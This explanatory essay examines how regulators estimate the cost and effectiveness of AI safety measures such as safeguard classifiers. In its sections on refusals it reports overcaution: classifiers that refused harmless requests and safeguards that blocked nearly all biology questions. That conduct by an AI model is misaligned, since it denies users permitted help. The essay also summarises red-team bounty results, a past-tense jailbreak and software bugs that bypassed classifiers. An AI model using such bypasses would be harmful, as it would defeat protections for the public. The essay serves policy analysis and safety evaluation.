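# Who should estimate the costs and effectiveness of AI safety measures for regulators?

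## What does a regulator need to know about a safety measure, and who can tell it?

Before a government regulates a hazardous technology, for example by making car makers fit a part or power stations install a filter, its officials normally estimate what the measure will cost and how much harm it will prevent. They set out these estimates in a document called an impact assessment. Officials now face the same task with artificial intelligence (AI). The European Union, South Korea and California have all passed laws on AI risk, and officials there and elsewhere have to judge safety measures whose cost and effectiveness few people outside the AI companies know.

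A safety measure is anything a developer does, or has to do by law, to lower the chance or size of harm from an AI system. The developer is the company that builds the system and would carry out the measure. The estimator is whoever produces a figure for the measure's cost or effectiveness, and may be the developer, a government economist, a university group, a consultancy or a campaigner. The developer usually knows the most about a measure's cost and effectiveness, but it often gains if officials believe one figure over another.

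### The decisions that turn on these estimates

The most familiar decision is whether to require a measure of every developer. In the United States, Executive Order 12866 requires federal agencies to assess the costs and benefits of "significant" rules and send the assessment to the White House for review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking*. The Office of Management and Budget, which runs the review, issued new guidance for these assessments in 2023, then rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2025). The Trump administration also extended the requirement to independent agencies, over which the president has less control. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis Under the Trump Administration* (2025) counts this among the three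 most important changes for this kind of analysis.

Sometimes a developer proposes a safety measure and an official has to decide whether to accept it. Much AI governance so far works like this. Companies write frontier safety frameworks, documents that state which dangerous capabilities would trigger which protections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, explains that California's 2025 law SB 53 sets transparency requirements for these frameworks, and that the European Union's Code of Practice gives guidance on evaluating and reducing risk for the most advanced models. An official with the power to object to a framework needs to know whether the proposed measure removes enough of the risk, and whether a stricter one would be worth its cost.

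The estimates also matter when a developer asks for an exemption. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2750* (2025), would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules they consider obstructive. AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, lists the bill as not enacted as of February 2026. The applicant would supply the estimate. Tech Policy Press' *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes Program to Waive Federal Regulations* reports that it must demonstrate how the potential benefits of its product "outweigh the risks", after allowing for any mitigation. A waiver would last two years and could be renewed up to four times, for a maximum of ten years. The agency whose rule would be waived would have 90 days to respond. If it neither decided nor asked for more time, the director of the White House science office could presume that it had no objection.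 If an agency could not produce its own estimate in 90 days, the applicant's would in practice stand.

### Cost, effectiveness and the baseline

One example of a safety measure is a safeguard classifier, a program that screens an AI model's conversations and blocks dangerous answers, such as instructions for growing a pathogen.

The cost of a safety measure is everything that anyone gives up because of it. For a classifier, a second program that reads each conversation, this includes the extra computing, usually given as a percentage of what the model uses without the measure. It also includes the work of the staff who build the classifier and retrain it when attackers find a way round it, and any delay to the model's release. Lost use counts too. If the classifier blocks a biology student's harmless question, she loses the answer, and the company loses revenue if she moves her subscription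 elsewhere. Her loss doesn't appear in the developer's accounts, which is one reason the cost of a measure can differ from the company's expenses even when the accounts are accurate.

Effectiveness is how much the measure reduces expected harm compared with the baseline. It is easy to confuse with a test score. A classifier might stop 95% of the attacks in a laboratory test but remove far less than 95% of the risk, because the few people able to do real damage may also be the ones who get past it, or may switch to another company's model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, but adds that they need extra computing and remain vulnerable to some attacks.

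The baseline is what would happen without the measure, including what developers would do anyway. Developers already do quite a lot with classifiers. In 2025, several announced that they could not rule out dangerous capabilities in new models and applied heightened safeguards as a precaution, although no law required them to. Requiring classifiers would therefore change little at those companies but a lot at a company that had none.

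It also matters whether a figure is an advance ("ex ante") estimate, made before the measure is in force, or a later ("ex post") measurement of what the measure actually cost or achieved. Nearly all the figures a regulator sees when deciding are advance estimates. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) is typical. Its baseline was a "do nothing" option in which Britain changed no rules and the European Union adopted the April 2021 draft of its AI Act. Compared with that baseline, the department estimated that its preferred option would cost £387.0 million over ten years and bring £35.9 million in benefits, a net loss of £351.1 million.

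The department still preferred the option. The £35.9 million covered only the extra demand for AI products that greater public trust would bring. The department listed the reduction in harm to consumers, which was much of the reason for regulating, as a benefit without a money value. The cost estimates also relied on weak assumptions, including that 80% of 3,269 AI businesses and 10% of some 430,000 businesses using AI would take action to comply. The department planned a review within three years of implementation, when measurements could replace such guesses.

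### The arithmetic

For a single kind of harm, the comparison fits in one line:

net benefit = r × p × L − C

Here p is the chance of the harm in a given year under the baseline, L is the loss if it happens, r is the share of the risk that the measure removes, and C is the measure's annual cost. If a measure acts on several harms, each has its own r, p and L, and the products rpL are added together.

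The figures in this example are invented. If the chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe is 1% a year and the loss would be $50 billion, the expected loss is $500 million a year. A classifier that removes 40% of the risk prevents $200 million of that loss, so if it costs $100 million a year, its net benefit is $100 million a year. If it costs $250 million instead, the net benefit is −$50 million. The net benefit is also −$50 million if the classifier costs $100 million but removes only 10% of the risk, because it then prevents only $50 million of expected loss.

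With these numbers, the measure breaks even at a cost of $200 million or at an r of 20%, so a large enough error in either estimate would reverse the decision. An opponent of the rule doesn't have to show that the classifier is useless, because persuading the regulator to double the cost estimate would eliminate the net benefit.

The baseline can distort the estimate as much as either. Suppose that, with no rule, the developer would run a weaker classifier that removes 25% of the original risk for $60 million a year. The rule then removes only another 15 percentage points, worth $75 million, for an extra $40 million, so the true net benefit is $35 million. An agency could use individually defensible figures and still report a net benefit of $160 million, by claiming the full 40% but counting only the extra spending. A developer could do the same and report a net loss of $25 million, by counting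 the full $100 million but only the extra 15 points.

For rare disasters, p and L are probably much less certain than r or C. In the example, the classifier loses $80 million a year if p is 0.1% and gains $900 million if p is 5%. Precise estimates of r and C are still useful, because p and L describe the harm and are the same for every measure against it. A regulator who can't settle p and L can still compare measures by their cost per percentage point of risk removed, which depends only on r and C. For the classifier in the first example, that cost is $2.5 million.

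Some official tests depend even more on C. Executive Order 14192, which President Trump signed in January 2025, requires agencies to repeal ten existing rules for each new one and to ensure that the savings more than offset the new rule's estimated cost. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* argues that this effectively replaces a benefit–cost test with a comparison of costs and cost savings. If the think tank is right, r, p and L drop out of the formula, and whoever estimates the cost largely determines the result.

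### What the developer can see and the regulator cannot

The company holds most of the evidence for r and C. Its accounts show what the computing and staff cost. Its test results show how many attacks the classifier stopped, and its usage logs show how many innocent questions it blocked. Even the baseline is partly private, since it depends on what the company would have done without a rule, which only its managers might know.

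The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that policymakers currently have limited access to information about how effective different mitigations are, and treats this as a problem separate from the gaps in the science. Developers know what safety problems came up during development and how their models did in internal tests, but they keep much of this information to themselves, in some cases for good reasons such as security or trade secrets.

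*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) traces the same imbalance to seven sources, including access to the model, documentation, post-release logs, computing power and in-house analysis tools. The list shows how little a regulator gains from obtaining any one of these. Disputes over AI evidence have mostly centred on access to the model and, increasingly, to data, but the paper calls the logs the primary source of information about how a system behaves and how people use it. An official who could query a model all day would learn something about which attacks its classifier stops, but not how often ordinary customers trigger it or what the company pays to run it.

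A regulator also can't build a copy of the model to test the measure on. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5 times each year since 2020.

A regulator may not know that a model exists if a company uses it only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators cannot independently determine which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them, and that SB 53 has no registration requirement and relies on the state to identify the companies it covers. As a remedy, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes disclosures about these models' capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, but does not include cost as a category. A regulator who received all of these disclosures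 could judge r better but would still have to find C elsewhere.

The developer's advantage has limits, though, because it doesn't know all the true numbers either. It may be able to work out the computing bill from its accounts, but it cannot establish r that way. Nobody can yet give robust, quantified assurance that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour, and good results in tests before release do not reliably predict what happens afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a case in which researchers got past a model's safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. A developer that had never tested such requests could have reported a high r in good faith. The developer also has no special records from which to estimate p and L. A security service or a public health agency may well know more about how many people want to carry out an attack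 and how much a country would lose from one.

### Who gains from which error

A beneficiary is a party that gains if others believe a particular estimate, whether that estimate is too high or too low. The table covers the parties that most often supply figures on safety measures. It leaves out p and L because the pattern there is simple, with supporters of a measure gaining from high values and opponents from low ones.

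| Party | Cost error it gains from | Effectiveness error it gains from | What it stands to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer resisting a mandate | Too high | Too low | No rule, or a weaker one |
| Developer seeking approval for its own measure | Too low | Too high | Acceptance, with nothing stricter on top |
| Developer seeking an exemption | Too high for the rule | Too low for the rule, too high for its own substitute | The waiver |
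| Firm that already has the measure | Too low, above all for its rivals | Too high | A rule that burdens competitors more than itself |
| Seller of safeguards | Too low | Too high | Customers who must buy by law |
| Agency defending its own rule | Too low | Too high | A rule that survives review and lawsuits |
| Agency under orders to cut rules | Too high | Too low | A larger saving to report |
| Group campaigning for a measure | Too low | Too high | Adoption of the measure |
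| Auditor who depends on fees | Whichever the paying client prefers | Whichever the paying client prefers | The next contract |

Developers appear in several rows with opposite interests, and the same company can be in two of them in the same month. It may tell one official that a mandatory classifier would be ruinously expensive and tell another that the very similar one it has designed is cheap and works well. Regulators therefore can't correct for bias by applying a standard discount to every industry cost estimate, because some of those estimates are already too low.

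Public bodies have interests too. Agency officials who have spent three years on a rule want it to survive. Higher-level review of the agency's work is not neutral either, since part of its purpose, as The Regulatory Review notes, is to ensure that the regulation and the analysis align with the current administration's priorities. An estimator is strictly independent only if it neither gains from the result nor depends for its income on those who do. Many auditors don't meet that standard, because the company being audited commonly pays them.

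The firm that wants a rule imposed on its own industry is the least intuitive entry, and the theory behind it comes from antitrust economics. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) argued that a dominant firm could hurt its competitors without selling at a loss by raising their costs. Regulation is one way to do this. They wrote that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while being "virtually costless to the predator".

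Their model has one dominant firm, which sets the price, and a fringe of small firms, each of which produces until the cost of one more unit equals the price. The dominant firm serves the remaining demand. If a requirement raises every firm's costs, but the small firms' costs by more, the small firms supply less at the old price, some of their customers turn to the dominant firm, and the price goes up. The dominant firm's profit rises if the price it can charge for its original output increases by more than its own average cost.

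Suppose, again with invented figures, that a compulsory classifier adds 5 cents to the leading developer's average cost of answering a thousand requests and 40 cents to a small rival's marginal cost, and that the market price rises by 20 cents. After paying for its classifier, the leader earns 15 cents more on every thousand requests, even if no rival goes out of business. But if all the customers would stop buying at the slightest increase, the price could not rise and the leader would gain nothing.

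This seems plausible in AI, because a company that has already built a classifier has paid most of the engineering cost and can spread the rest over a very large number of users. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), a mathematical study of rules that make AI providers prove their own compliance, warns that such rules may have a similar side effect, raising the cost of entering the market and strengthening well-resourced incumbents.

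The incumbent's figure may be an accurate estimate of what the measure costs at its own scale, but an official may mistake it for the cost to everyone. Officials can avoid this error by asking whose cost the figure describes. They would be wrong, however, to reject a measure because a large firm stands to gain from it. Salop and Scheffman concluded that a strategy that raises costs and prices without raising demand lowers welfare, but they counted only the welfare of consumers and firms in the market. A safety measure also protects people who never bought the product, so a mandate can benefit the incumbent and still have r × p × L larger than C.

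Likewise, for every row of the table, an estimator's interest is a reason to check a figure but does not prove it false. The interested party is very often the only one to have measured anything, so a regulator who rejected every such figure would have few left. Other industries have a long record on whether interested estimators produce different numbers from disinterested ones.

*Position* (2025) gives a cost estimate that outsiders can check. The paper argues for a law that would make leading developers release small "analog" versions of their models for outside researchers to study. It estimates the cost at $92,759 per model, about 0.1% of the training budget for a leading system. A low figure clearly helps the paper's case, but the estimate is broken down into steps, with the hours of computing for each and a cloud provider's public prices. Deriving the small model from the large one,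 for instance, takes 1,000 hours and costs $12,290. Anyone can redo the sum and see that it covers only direct costs. A regulator would still have to ask what the developer's staff time is worth and what its competitors might learn from the release.

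## How is the cost of an AI safety measure measured?

A safeguard classifier can make every answer slower, in addition to the extra computing, staff time, refused requests and delay already mentioned. The developer pays for the computing and the staff, while the other three costs fall partly on its customers. The developer's private cost can therefore be well below the cost to society. It can also be higher, because if a refused customer gets the same answer from a rival company, the developer loses a sale but society loses very little.

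| Component | Evidence for it | Who holds the evidence | What an outsider can work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | Metered computing, or the amount of text processed multiplied by prices | The developer and its cloud supplier | A fair estimate, given the average length of a conversation |
| Staff and testing | Payroll, contracts, payments to testers | The developer and its contractors | Very little, unless the developer publishes it |
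| Harmless requests refused | Usage logs, plus a judgement about which requests were harmless | The developer; each customer knows its own | The refusal rate on a set of test questions, but not on real traffic |
| Slower answers | Timings with and without the measure | The developer | Exact timings for public classifiers, only total times for a closed product |
| Delayed release | Sales forecasts and release plans | The developer's managers | The dates, but not what would have happened otherwise |

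### Extra computing

Most of the published figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one classifier that read users' requests and another that read the model's answers. It estimates that together they added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model.

They didn't meter the computing. They took 1,000 exchanges from the Claude.ai website and counted the tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies charge. The average exchange had 19,323 tokens of input and 607 of output. They then multiplied these numbers by the prices that Anthropic charges outside customers for each model. Leaving out a negligible term, the sum is:

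overhead = h × (N + M) / (a × N + b × M)

N and M are the numbers of input and output tokens, a and b are the guarded model's prices for each, and h is the input price of the model used for the classifiers. The list prices per million tokens at the time were $3 (a) and $15 (b) for the guarded model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and $0.80 (h) for the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. An average exchange therefore cost about 6.7 cents, and the classifiers cost about 1.6 cents, or 23.8% of that. The small difference from the published figure is probably due to rounding.

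An outsider can redo the calculation only because the researchers published N and M. If the average exchange had 1,000 tokens of input and 600 of output, the overhead would be 11%, and a regulator who couldn't see the traffic would have no way to choose between the two figures. Prices are also an imperfect substitute for costs, because they include a profit margin that may differ between the two models.

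A year later, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported a system that needed much less computing. They first built a single classifier that read each answer together with the request. This was harder to fool but used about 50% more computing than the previous generation. Next they put a smaller classifier in front of it, which read all the traffic and passed about 10% of it to the larger one. Together with newer underlying models and more efficient software, this cut computing by a factor of 5.4. Finally they replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the internal signals that the guarded model already produces while it writes an answer. The probe needs almost no extra computing and passes on about 5.5% of the traffic. The finished system used over 40 times less computing than the single classifier from the first step.

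Combining the two papers' figures gives a cost of 23.7% × 1.5 / 40, or about 0.9% of what a developer spends on running its models. For a developer that spends $1 billion a year, the cost falls from $237 million to about $9 million. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a similar figure of roughly 1%.

This conversion is rough because the baselines don't match. The 50% is relative to a version of the older classifiers that guarded a different model from the one in the 2025 paper. The final system was tested on a third model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic's 1% refers to traffic on a fourth, Claude Opus 4. The guarded model matters because overhead is a percentage of that model's cost, and Opus 4's list price was five times Sonnet 4.5's. At list prices, a classifier that reads 5.5% of exchanges of the 2025 average length would add about 0.3% to the cost of Opus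 4 but 1.6% to that of Sonnet 4.5. (Flagged conversations may well be longer than average, which would raise both figures.) These overheads are all far below 23.7%, so there isn't much doubt that the overhead fell. But a regulator who applied the 1% to a cheaper model could be wrong by a factor of five.

An advance estimate can therefore be out of date within a year. In the first section's invented example, a classifier prevented $200 million of expected loss a year. An official using the first paper would have estimated its cost at $237 million and rejected it, while a colleague using the second would have estimated $9 million and accepted it, even though both calculated correctly.

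Both figures also come from the developer, and no outside measurement of either seems to be public. *Constitutional Classifiers++* appeared in the proceedings of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, but conference reviewers don't audit a company's traffic. The best corroboration comes from another developer, Google DeepMind, whose *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar design, in which a larger model is used only when the probe's result is uncertain. This design performed better than the larger model alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. That makes a 40-fold saving more believable, but it compares two ways of classifying, so it doesn't show what percentage classification adds to the cost of the guarded model. Anthropic still used a probe followed by a second model on Claude Opus 5 in 2026, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, though no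 newer percentage for it seems to be public.

### Staff and testing

None of these percentages includes the work of building and testing the classifiers, though the 2025 paper gives some figures for testing. Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get past a prototype and paid them a total of $95,000, mostly for partial successes. Sharma and colleagues estimated that the testers spent about 4,720 hours (range 3,242 to 7,417), but warned that this might be too high because it relied on the testers' own reports.

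The developer's $95,000 comes to about $20 an hour, which is low pay for a group that included university professors and experienced security testers. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, their labour was worth $472,000, and the developer paid for about a fifth of it. The testers donated the rest, some of them presumably because they enjoyed the challenge. An official who used the $95,000 in an impact assessment would get the developer's cost about right but underestimate the cost to society.

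The same exercise shows how easily an estimator can combine figures from different versions of a measure. The prototype that people attacked for those thousands of hours refused about 44% of all Claude.ai traffic, too much for a usable product. The 23.7% overhead came from a later, more lenient version that Sharma and colleagues tested with automated attacks. An estimate that used the human testing as evidence of strength and 23.7% as the overhead would not describe either version.

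Salary costs are harder to find. The 2025 paper lists more than 40 authors, but an outsider can't tell how many months each of them spent on it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that in the month before Claude Fable 5 was released, the company moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cybersecurity safeguards. It doesn't give a headcount. Even a complete payroll would probably understate the cost, because the company also gave up whatever those people would otherwise have built.

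### Refused requests

The 2025 paper reported that the classifiers raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The 2026 paper's figure of 0.05% comes from a much larger sample, a month of traffic on Sonnet 4.5. During that month the system ran in "shadow", judging real requests without users seeing the result.

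Anthropic describes the change as an 87% drop, but that probably overstates the improvement. The 0.38% is an increase in the share of conversations refused, compared with a model without classifiers, while the 0.05% is the share of individual queries that the system flagged. Cunningham and colleagues also report a refusal rate of 0.073% for their own version of the older classifiers, and the new system's rate is about a third lower than that. Two intermediate designs refused fewer requests than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but needed more computing power.

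To turn a refusal rate into a cost, someone has to decide what a lost answer is worth. Suppose a developer handles 10 billion requests a year and its classifier wrongly refuses 0.05% of them, or 5 million. If each refusal costs the user $1 of time, the total is $5 million, which is more than half the computing bill of $9 million. If the users are chemists who each lose $100 of time doing an afternoon's work by hand, the total is $500 million. Refusals cluster among people whose work resembles the misuse the classifier is meant to block, which an average refusal rate doesn't show. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions.

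The newest figures suggest that this component has grown. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that sent requests on some topics to a less capable model. The company reported that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, so the 5% isn't comparable with the earlier 0.05%. But Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards blocked almost all biology questions at launch. An update in August cut the biology diversions by about 85% in the company's own tests, although Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. A diverted user loses only the difference between the two models' answers, but that difference could be large for someone looking for a new medicine. The patients who would have to wait for the medicine aren't Anthropic's customers, and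 their losses don't appear in its accounts.

Between 2025 and 2026, the computing cost fell sharply. The cost of lost use probably rose, because the models had become capable enough for Anthropic to block whole subjects. An estimator who reported only the computing overhead would have missed the larger change.

Outsiders can check refusals to some extent. A customer can count its own, and a researcher can send harmless questions and count how many go unanswered. This test would miss some refusals, because the classifiers on Opus 5 also scan files, search results and the model's memory of earlier conversations. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that text the user never typed can trigger them.

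Refusals also have to be visible to be counted. Fable 5's safeguards against helping people develop rival AI models initially worked without telling the user. Anthropic then made them visible and promised to give software developers a reason when their requests were flagged, according to a company statement reproduced on the blog of Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. The company said it had hidden the safeguards to release the model quickly and called this "the wrong tradeoff". It did not immediately respond when a journalist asked it to quantify Fable 5's refusals, according to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*.

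### Slower answers

Outsiders can measure this component best, because anyone can download a public classifier and time it. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that a separate classifier took 50 to 90 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card, while a probe that shared the main model's computation took about 4 milliseconds. Classifiers that write out their reasoning before deciding are slower. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) cites an earlier test in which unrestricted reasoning added 170.7% to a classifier's running time, and reasoning limited to one sentence added 34.9%.

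The times are falling here too. *RealGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that takes 57 milliseconds, compared with 792 for an earlier reasoning classifier of the same size, and is slightly more accurate at spotting harmful requests. Nobody would notice 57 milliseconds in a chat, but an AI agent that makes 1,000 calls one after another would be delayed by about a minute with the faster classifier and 13 minutes with the slower one.

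For a closed product, an outsider can time the whole answer, but usually only the developer can also time the same model without its classifier.

### Delayed release

The cost of delay is the hardest component to estimate because it depends on sales and uses that never happened. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. On June 12, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, the US government barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to either model (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned 19 days later, on July 1. Anthropic gave no figure for the cost in its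 account of the episode, and nobody else seems to have published one.

It isn't clear that Anthropic could produce a good estimate. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so even the company had almost no sales data from which to project sales for the missing 19 days.

Suppose the model would have earned $10 million a day. The simplest estimate of the loss from a 19-day delay is then $190 million. But most customers could go back to an older Claude model. If Anthropic kept 70% of the revenue that way, it lost $57 million in revenue, and if serving the lost customers would have cost 40% of what they paid, it lost $34 million in profit. The cost to society is different. When customers moved to a rival during the delay, Anthropic lost revenue, but much of it was the rival's gain, and the customers lost only the difference in quality. Users for whom no other model was good enough, however,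 could have lost more than they would ever have paid. With these invented numbers, someone could defend either $190 million or a small fraction of it, depending on how expensive they wanted the delay to look.

The cost of pausing training is even harder to estimate, because the product doesn't exist yet and nobody knows how good it would have been or whether a competitor would have released a similar one first.

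Developers can also reduce delay by accepting other costs. Anthropic explains in its August post on biology that it blocked nearly all biology questions at launch because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access by "weeks or months". This reduced delay but increased refusals, so a regulator who asked only about delay would conclude that the safeguards had cost almost nothing.

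### Will AI make compliance cheaper?

If the cost of a measure can fall as fast as the computing overhead did, a regulator might prefer to wait. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) develop this idea in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a working paper from the Institute for Law and AI. They say they are generally on opposite sides of the debate about how strictly to regulate AI. They argue that AI systems will soon do much of the work that regulation demands, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, watching for security incidents, writing transparency reports and corresponding with regulators. For any fixed level of safety, compliance should therefore become cheaper as AI improves.

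They propose writing this into law with an "automatability trigger", which would keep a rule from taking effect until AI can do most of the compliance work at an acceptable price. Their example is a law against exporting models that would help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. It would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated tool could identify such models for at most $10,000 per model, with no more than 1% false positives and 1% false negatives. A trigger would limit the cost for every firm, whereas existing proposals usually protect small firms by exempting them.

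The classifier papers give the prediction some support. Sharma and colleagues used AI to generate their training data and many of their practice attacks, so they could adapt the classifiers without collecting examples by hand. But people still do much of the work. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the 2026 system, and Anthropic needed several weeks and advice from a range of experts to rewrite its biology rules. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that some tasks require human input or physical presence. They also accept that AI can't shorten a waiting period set by law, such as a six-month delay before a developer may release its model's weights (the numbers that make up the model).

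A more serious problem is that the argument mainly concerns tasks, and two of the largest costs of a classifier may not be tasks. If a company blocks biology questions because it can't yet tell a vaccine researcher from an attacker, automating paperwork doesn't get the researcher an answer. Better AI might make the blocking more precise, as the August update did, but it also makes the guarded model more dangerous, which is why Anthropic blocked so broadly. The prediction holds for a fixed level of safety, but the level that a regulator wants will probably rise as models become more capable, and then the total cost could go up even while each task gets cheaper.

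O'Keefe and Frazier point out that a rule tied to a trigger could take effect too late if the dangerous ability arrives before the tool that detects it. They also concede that how much an AI tool reduces costs would be difficult to define and measure, and that it would be harder to predict what regulated firms would save.

The companies that sell the tools and the developers that would use them are best placed to make that measurement. The sellers would want the Secretary to find that the conditions are met, while developers that opposed the law would want the Secretary to find that they are not.

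## How is the effectiveness of an AI safety measure measured?

A developer cannot record the harm its classifier prevented, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Estimators therefore start with something they can observe, usually a test in which people try to get past the classifier, and use the results to infer the reduction in expected loss. This inference requires four claims, each of which depends on the one before.

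| Claim | Evidence | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The measure works in a test | Number of failures, and the hours or money needed to find one | What counts as a failure, and whether the testers were good enough |
| It works in everyday use | Usage logs, trial runs on real requests, incident reports | How many attacks nobody noticed |
| It lowers the chance of harm | Tests of how much the model helps an untrained person | How many people would try, how long they would persist and what they would do instead |
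| It lowers expected loss | Losses from comparable events, if there are any | The size of a loss that has never happened |

In the first section's formula, r is the share of the risk removed. Estimating r requires the first three claims, and multiplying r by p and L gives the fourth.

### From a test to everyday use

*Path to Astra* (2026), by ChatGPT developer OpenAI, reports a typical test score. In OpenAI's tests, someone tries to talk a model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

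The share of requests that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, almost a fivefold improvement. But an attacker can try more than once, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one success 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because someone whose first nine ideas failed may not have a good tenth one. OpenAI also runs classifiers and restricts suspicious accounts, and a score for the model's own refusals probably doesn't include the effect of these measures. Any of these corrections could be large, so a regulator can't take r directly from the score.

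The choice of test cases matters too. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra explains that the company retested the model against methods that had worked in earlier rounds. This is a sensible way to stop old weaknesses from coming back, but it measures resistance to methods that OpenAI already knew about. (The company also ran new automated attacks.)

A measure can also fail because someone installed it badly. Cunningham and colleagues, who built the cheaper Anthropic classifiers, found that bugs in the surrounding software could let users bypass the classifiers, however good they were. Testing the classifiers alone would miss these bugs.

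The best evidence on everyday use comes from real traffic. For OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, researchers took old conversations between users and GPT-5.5 and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final answer to each. An automated grader then counted the answers that broke OpenAI's rules. The researchers predicted, for example, that 8.6 of every 100,000 answers would break the rule on harassment. When they tested the method on GPT-5.5, whose real record they had, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rarer kinds of violation.

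This is good evidence about ordinary failures but weaker evidence about deliberate misuse. The conversations came only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and someone planning an attack might well opt out. The forecast also covers only what the model would write before any classifier blocks it.

### Thirteen failures and two

Anthropic's tests of its classifiers show that even a very large test can settle little. Cunningham and colleagues offered testers rewards of up to $35,000 for getting past four successive systems. The testers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A failure counted as serious if a single method obtained answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. AI graders scored the answers.

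| System | Queries | Serious failures | Failures per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Single classifier that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0088 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Small classifier in front of a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Probe in front of a classifier (final system) | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

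The paper gives the counts and rates. The intervals come from a standard calculation, which assumes failures occur randomly at a constant average rate (a Poisson distribution). Each interval covers the true rates reasonably compatible with the count.

The single classifier's failure rate was less than half that of the older pair, but it had only two failures, and the interval for its rate contains the older pair's entire interval. If the two systems were equally strong, the 15 failures would split roughly in proportion to the queries each received, and the single classifier would have two or fewer about a quarter of the time by chance. These counts therefore don't establish that the single classifier was an improvement. To have a good chance of confirming a difference of that size, Anthropic would have needed more than 2 million queries against each system.

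The final system had only one failure, but if it were no stronger than the oldest, it would still do at least that well by luck about one time in seven. The evidence of progress is stronger when the three newer designs are combined. Together they had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, and a gap that large in their favour would occur by luck less than 5% of the time. So the newer designs are probably stronger as a group, although we can't tell from the counts which of them is best.

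Even this is generous, because the test conditions changed between systems. The systems guarded different models, though the researchers don't think this affected the first comparison much. For the last two systems, they also replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and stopped charging testers' queries against a credit allowance. If testers then sent more queries per idea, the rate per query would fall even if the safeguard were no stronger. Queries also aren't independent, since one person may send thousands while working on a single method, so the true intervals are probably wider than those in the table.

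The researchers also consider how long testers took to find a failure. On the older system, testers found four methods that worked on all eight questions, and reported taking an average of 27 hours. On the single classifier, they found one such method after 100 hours. This supports the claim of improvement, but it compares four cases with one. Serious failures took an average of 33 hours to find on the next system, and the only one on the final system took 30. The single classifier therefore looks strongest by average time, although the final system looks strongest by failure rate. Cunningham and colleagues rely mainly on the failure rate because the amount of testing differed so much between systems.

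According to a footnote in the paper, no paid tester found a method that worked on all eight questions for the third system in the table. Expert testers outside the paid programme did find such methods, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. This may matter more to a regulator than any of the figures above, because a result of "no failures found" depends partly on who did the testing.

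### From a failure to a harm

Even a perfectly accurate failure rate would leave open how much harm the classifier prevents. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, set out one way to get there. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below some limit.) First, testers try to get a set of harmful requests answered, and the developer records how many hours they spend on evading the safeguards. The developer then feeds the delay into a model of how people attempt a catastrophe:

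expected annual loss = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of serious attempts in a year and D is the damage if one succeeds. The function f(t) describes how long people keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The integral averages that chance over everyone who tries.

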